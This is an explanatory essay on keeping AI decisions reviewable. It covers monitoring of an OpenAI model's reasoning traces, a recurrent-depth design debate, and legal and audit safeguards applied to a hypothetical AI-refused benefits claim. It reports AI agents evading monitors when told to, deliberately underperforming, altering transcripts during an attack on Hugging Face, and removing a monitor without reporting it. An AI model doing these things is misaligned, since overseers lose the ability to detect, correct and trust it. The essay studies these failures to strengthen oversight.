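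Sometimes the model makes a record that the overseer never receives. OpenAI generally gives outsiders summaries instead of full traces. When AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Weaker traces also make other safety evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehavior about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other tests also suggest, but the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If a monitor went from catching 90% of cases to 45%, flags would halve with no change in behavior. Astra's monitorability probably did not fall that much, since monitors given only its actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

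OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the trace missed more than they had with Sol, while those that could also see the model's actions generally did much better. Monitors did worst on deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI said it probably could not catch reliably. But Astra could not conceal reasoning that it had to write out to complete a task, which supports the argument that necessary reasoning is the hardest to hide. This result also makes the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes more worrying, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

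### Going round the same layers

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation between one written token and the next. An ordinary language model passes each token through its stack of layers once, whereas a model with recurrent depth runs one block of layers several times before writing each token (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

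Suppose a model has 32 layers and runs the middle 16 three times. Each token then goes through 8 + (3 × 16) + 8 = 64 layers of computation, although the developer has to store only 32. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But an overseer can't read the intermediate results as text, because they are lists of numbers.

Astra still writes traces, though Kahn's article says the final answer is the only natural language such a model produces. That would be true only if the model did all its reasoning in the loop. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers does not suppress a trace. It may let the model reach an answer in fewer written steps, but so would making an ordinary model larger.

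Some safety experts were alarmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, comes closest to putting such a red line in writing, but it is milder. It warns that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on traces to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

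Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the traces legible. He said the depth of computation in its leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra does not reason at great length between tokens, and the most alarming early reactions were wrong about it. Several critics were more concerned about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Developers can also add loops much more easily than layers.

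The remaining dispute is over how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's results. OpenAI said it was quite confident that design changes did not explain the model's greater control over its traces. That statement does not cover the longer time horizon without written reasoning, where extra computation between tokens should have the most effect. Pachocki claimed more broadly that monitoring was getting harder for reasons independent of design changes. Outsiders cannot check either claim without access to the model.

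Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to grade many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the trace separate from the graded output. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Third, initial training on large amounts of text now makes models much more capable before they write any reasoning. If he is right, a ban on recurrent depth would leave most of the problem in place.

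## Which safeguards carry over to AI oversight

Courts, auditors, journals and hospitals have always supplemented written reasons with rules about dates, custody, late additions and checking, and an overseer could apply most of these rules to an AI system. The rules matter more as reasoning traces get less informative, and models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Rules that stop someone from changing a record later are fairly easy to apply to AI, but it is not easy to carry over rules that work because people think harder when they must answer for a decision or because they fear punishment for lying.

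### Dates, logs and additions

Companies manipulated stock option dates much less once they had to report each grant to the SEC within two days, because they could not alter the date on the report. For an AI system, the equivalent is software that sends the input, trace and answer to an outside body as the model runs. If the material is confidential, the agency can instead send a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if even one comma in the file changes. Nobody can read Walls's medical history from the hash, but if the agency later produces a trace, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and check whether the text has changed.

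Requiring reasons to be recorded by a fixed date achieves less for a model than for a company. The date proves that nobody rewrote the model's reasoning trace after a complaint, but it can't show that the trace produced the answer. Deadlines help with people because, when they record their reasons, they often don't yet know which ones they will need. A model's training may have rewarded reasons that graders accept, so its trace can suit a reviewer from the start.

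Every attempt also has to be dated. Because software usually picks a model's words partly at random, an agency could run the same claim twenty times and submit only the trace that reads best. This would repeat the lawyer's private search for a good reason, with almost no effort. The outside body should therefore be notified of each run when it starts, before anyone knows what the model will write.

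A log that the agent cannot write to carries over best. Separate software records which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what it sent. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The log should preferably be outside the operator's control too. When a patient sues a hospital, the hospital usually holds the audit trail, and an AI operator could likewise end up holding the evidence in a case against it.

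Logs are much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Even if the system opened Dr. Novotney's letter, the letter may have had no effect on the refusal. But if the system never received the letter's text in any form, it cannot have taken the letter into account.

Doctors may add to a note if they mark the addition as late. An overseer can treat a model's later explanations the same way, by storing each one separately with its date, the model version and the exact question that prompted it, since the wording of the question can change the answer. A summary of a trace also needs a label, because it is written later and outsiders often receive nothing else.

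### Grounds, plans and missing reasons

The DACA ruling distinguishes elaborating on an old reason from adding a new one. If the only stated ground for refusing Walls is that Novotney contradicted himself, the agency should not be able to defend the refusal by arguing that Dr. Geffen's assessment was better, because nobody with authority refused Walls on that ground.

But a trace can omit something that influenced the answer, as the thyroid diagnoses omitted the patient's sex. If a court confined both sides to the stated grounds, it would never review the hidden one. The agency should therefore be barred from using late reasons to save a decision, while Walls should be allowed to attack it with any evidence, however late. The census case worked roughly this way, since the internal documents could be used to discredit the Secretary's stated reason but not to supply a new one.

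Researchers who preregister a study file a plan and report where they departed from it. A coding agent can also list, before it starts, which files it will change and which systems it will contact, and separate software can compare the list with the log. The comparison should not depend on the agent's own report, which in OpenAI's case did not mention that the monitor had been removed. Vague wording causes as much trouble here as it does in psychology. The instruction to monitor "as appropriate" left room for removing the monitor, whereas a list of files the agent may not touch would not have.

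A system that rules on benefit claims has little to plan, because it reads a file and answers. The agency can instead submit a plan in advance that states which model version it will use, how many times it will run each claim, how it will test for bias, and which results would make it stop using the system. The agency then can't choose a flattering test after seeing the results.

A company without hedge documents loses hedge accounting, and an agency that gives no reasons usually loses in court. A matching rule for AI would void a refusal if the trace is missing or too short to follow, and would send the claim to a person. This penalty must not be used in the model's training, because that would be another way of grading the trace. Even outside training, it may encourage padded traces, because agencies will prefer to buy models whose traces look complete.

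### Checking a trace against something else

None of these rules can establish that a trace is true. The unsupported entries in the emergency doctors' notes were exposed only because observers were in the room. A reviewer of an AI decision also needs a second source, such as the log, the original file or new runs of the model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by everything an overseer can examine, including actions and outputs. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A reviewer then has the least other evidence to check the reasoning against.

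Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI found that monitors did far better when they read a model's trace than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. That advantage may shrink if later models also write less informative traces, as GPT-6 Astra does.

| Safeguard | What it does for people | AI version | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date fixed by someone else | Makes backdating hard | Send every run, or its hash, to an outside body | Yes, but it can't show what produced the answer |
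| A log the writer cannot edit | Exposes altered entries | Have separate software record the agent's actions | Yes for actions, weakly for reasons |
| Late additions marked as late | Lets readers discount them | Store explanations and summaries apart from the trace | Yes |
| Elaboration allowed, new grounds refused | Keeps the choice with the official | Hold the agency to the grounds in its decision | Partly, because the claimant must be free to prove hidden grounds |
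| A plan filed first, with departures reported | Reveals choices made after the results | Compare planned actions and tests with the log | Partly, because agents report their own departures unreliably |
| Independent evidence | Tests whether the record is true | Compare the trace with the log, the file and reruns | Yes, and reruns make it stronger |
| A penalty for missing reasons | Gets people to write them | Give the decision no effect and let a person decide | Only if it stays out of training |

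### What a model cannot lose, and what a reviewer can repeat

An official who lies in a decision can lose her job, and an audit firm whose staff alter files can face a large penalty. A model has no money, license or career to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but training against bad traces may only make later traces look better. Sanctions therefore have to fall on the developer, the agency or the referee who signs. They are likely to work less well because whoever is punished did not write the reasons and may have had no way to notice that they were false.

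Expecting a reader may also help less with AI. People in Tetlock's experiments thought harder when they expected a reader whose views they didn't know, but copies of Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that the operators would *not* read the answer.

A court can order an agency to produce its file, but the agency may have only a summary of the trace if the developer keeps the rest. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe a case of such secrecy in Houston, where the school district used a statistical program to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company behind the program treated its method as a trade secret, and twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the results. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that buyers use procurement to secure the right to audit suppliers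 and obtain information from them. A supplier has much less reason to agree after a dispute has started.

A reviewer can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which no court can do with an official's decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes how researchers already use interventions like this to evaluate monitoring. To test a single disputed decision this way, the agency must have kept the exact model version, instructions, settings and case file. Because the model's answers vary, the reviewer runs the original file many times, then changes one fact and runs it the same number of times again. If the share of refusals falls sharply, that fact influenced the system's refusals, whether or not any reasoning trace mentions it.

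Drawing on Australian administrative law, Lyons and colleagues asked whether an appeal to an algorithm would produce the same decision, and whether anyone could make a new decision without an input that had been used in error. Rerunning a language model on the unchanged file mainly shows how stable its decision was. If the faulty input is removed first, the rerun shows how much that input mattered, which is close to the question a court faces after it finds an error.

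Reruns measure how the system tends to decide, so they can't prove what caused one particular refusal. The reviewer also has to think of the right fact to change, or the right two facts if either alone was enough for a refusal. The model must still exist, too. Henry notes that METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack; OpenAI said the model was no longer available even to its own researchers. An agent that acted on outside systems is harder to rerun than a program that read a file, because those systems have since changed.

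A reviewer with access to the model's activations can also use probes, though for now the results are better grounds for further investigation than for a finding.

### What a decision record should contain

These safeguards protect a record, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a standard for recording how a disputed claim received an official status, such as "refused" or "removed". Someone who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, derive it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes reached ten questions by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record left each one unanswered. For Walls, the answers might be:

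| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Walls asserts that he is too disabled to work |
| Why was this not already settled? | His doctors disagree |
| What material did the decider use? | The medical file and the hearing transcript |
| Who or what decided? | An AI system drafted the ruling and a referee approved it |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The rules for weighing medical opinions, applied to each doctor |
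| What status resulted, and for how long? | Refused, for the period up to the decision |
| What does that status not establish? | That Walls was malingering |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The medical evidence is complete |
| Can anyone derive it again? | The system's draft, yes; the referee's judgment, no |
| How can someone challenge it? | By an appeal, with the address, deadline and permitted grounds |

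Brandes then separates four properties of a record. Conformance means the record has the right form, for example that no answer is blank and no evidence is dated after the decision. Software can check this. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means the record describes the decision accurately, and checking this requires information from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

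A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong. Such a record is useful because it can help others find the error. In Walls's case, the human judge's statement was specific and, as far as anyone knows, sincere, so the court could find the mix-up between the doctors.

A basic format check missed most of the faults when used alone. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions, each with one fault. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks caught every planted fault, though Brandes had designed both the checks and the faults.

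Even the stricter checks could not detect a lie. In one invented record, two people had labeled a dataset item one way, while a third person and a model had disagreed. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone agreed. The false version passed every check and would have seemed usable to a reader. Only a record that the decider did not write, such as the labeling platform's log, could expose it. Brandes cites Zhao and colleagues, who showed that an audited party's own records cannot establish that it left nothing out. Language models make the problem worse because they can fluently fill in all ten answers for any decision, including one that nobody considered.

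Brandes also examined real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to send a version to a public database. The database form fully covers four of the ten questions and partly covers two. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could derive it again, or how to challenge it. The law does require platforms to tell users how to seek redress, but Brandes did not see the users' copies.

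Including a field on the form did not guarantee an answer either. Of 25 statements, each from a different platform, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field. Another admitted copying a date from elsewhere in the form so that it could upload the statement.

Twenty-five statements out of more than 4.7 billion can't show how common such failures are, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Brandes adopted the stricter reading after seeing 13 statements, but disclosed this and treated the original rule as primary. More fundamentally, Brandes did not test whether a sufficient record helps readers understand or challenge decisions any better than an ordinary one does.

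### Looking beyond one decision

Even a perfect record of Walls's refusal would not show that the agency had tested the system only on easy appeals. Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework called reviewability, which covers the whole process in four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. At each stage, those responsible ask who might later demand an account and what information that person would need. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that person.

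One safeguard is to record how people actually use the system, since this often differs from the official procedure. For example, a procedure manual might require a referee to read every file, but it would not show that the referee approves forty rulings an hour.

Reviewability suits a court or regulator looking for faults that affect many people, but it does not specify the format of individual records, and the reviewer usually has to assemble evidence from several stages. Brandes's record puts what one claimant needs in one place. An agency needs both, because it cannot detect a slight bias against women from a single refusal, or a mix-up between two doctors from an average. Lyons and colleagues similarly warn that individual appeals may never reveal a bias built into an algorithm, and suggest audits to find it.

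The EU's AI Act requires less than either proposal. It treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so developers must document how these systems were built and tested. The systems must also keep automatic logs to help people identify risks and monitor operation, but the Act sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A benefits system could therefore probably comply without keeping its traces or everything a reviewer would need for a rerun. The logs must be kept for at least six months, which is short for a dispute that may last years.

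These duties do not apply until December 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments delaying the duties are largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

### Walls's claim, refused by a machine

Suppose an AI system denies Walls's claim and a human referee approves the ruling, much as Nevada planned for unemployment appeals. The decision letter gives one reason, that Novotney contradicted his earlier statements. Walls appeals, and the agency has kept all the records it should.

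| Record | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The file available to the system | What the system could have used | What it did use |
| The system's log | Which documents it opened | Why it refused |
| The reasoning trace | Mistakes that appear in it | The absence of other influences |
| The decision letter | The ground the agency must defend | What produced the answer |
| The referee's approval log | How long she had the ruling open | Whether she thought about it |
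| The system's later explanation | What to check next | Anything, without other support |

The records conflict. In its trace, the system mentions the contradiction but gives more weight to treatment notes that describe Walls sitting comfortably. The letter does not mention those notes, and according to the log, the system never opened them. When the agency asks why it refused, the system answers that Geffen's assessment was more persuasive.

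The reviewer should rely on the log for what the system did and on the file for what the doctors wrote, rather than choose the account that sounds best or count how many records agree. The log shows that the system never opened the notes, so the part of the trace that describes reading them is unreliable. The file shows that the earlier statements were Geffen's, so the letter's only ground is false, which would normally be enough for an American court to send the claim back. The explanation about Geffen comes too late to save the refusal, even if it is true.

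A court could stop there. But the agency uses the same system for thousands of other claims, so the reviewer has good reason to find out what influenced the refusal. She writes down three changes she will test and runs each version of the file 100 times:

| Version of the file | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 82 |
| Doctors' names corrected | 47 |
| Names corrected, Geffen's assessment removed | 45 |
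| Names corrected, Novotney's letter moved to the front | 29 |

If correcting the names had no effect, there would be less than a 5% chance of a gap larger than about 13 points. The gap is 35 points, so the mix-up almost certainly mattered. Removing Geffen's assessment from the corrected file made hardly any difference, which gives the system's later explanation little support. The position of Novotney's letter did matter, though no mention of it appears in any record. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings didn't mention position either. Since position could affect every claimant whose main evidence comes late in the file, the agency should check other refusals for this effect.

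The reviewer listed her changes first because, with enough attempts, she would find an effect by chance. Scientists preregister their outcomes for the same reason.

This does not settle whether Walls should receive benefits. Given the corrected file, the system refuses the claim about half the time, so the agency must not be allowed to rerun the system until it produces the answer the agency wants. In five runs, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96%. A person with authority should decide the claim from the corrected file, preferably without seeing the first ruling, and write her own reasons.

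The reruns would help an English court more than an American one. English judges have to predict what the outcome would have been without the error, and 47 refusals in 100 reruns leave that in real doubt. American judges generally leave that question to the agency. They would also have good reason to be cautious about the reruns, which predict what the system would draft but not what the referee would approve.

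### What the records cost

Record-keeping changes how people work, often for the better. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about what they entered.

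However, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people altering information in bulk to meet performance targets and changing it back after an audit. The paper also lists subtler methods, such as delaying entries or classifying events favorably, but mostly as things people *may* do, so Brandes overstates the survey by reporting that respondents had described them. The percentages are rough because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years of experience.

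Forty-seven respondents said their organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. This can make the records misleading as evidence. A referee who knows that her approval times count toward her appraisal may leave each ruling open for five minutes while she does something else. The logged times would be accurate, but they would make her look more careful than she was.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with reruns. To rerun Walls's claim, the agency must keep his medical file exactly as the system received it, and a leak would expose far more about him than the decision does. Deleting data to protect privacy can also hinder oversight. In a police face-recognition system that Chappidi and colleagues mention, deleting the images of people the system did not recognize made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Cobbe and colleagues recommend strict access controls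 and a record of everyone who uses the stored data. These measures reduce the risk but add another log to maintain.

At a dollar per run, the 400 runs in Walls's case would cost $400, which is too much to spend on every claim but little compared with the cost of a court case. An agency could keep the file and log for every claim, then rerun only those that are appealed and a random sample of the rest. Nobody at the agency should know in advance which claims are in the sample, because KPMG's staff altered their old files once they knew which ones the inspectors would open.
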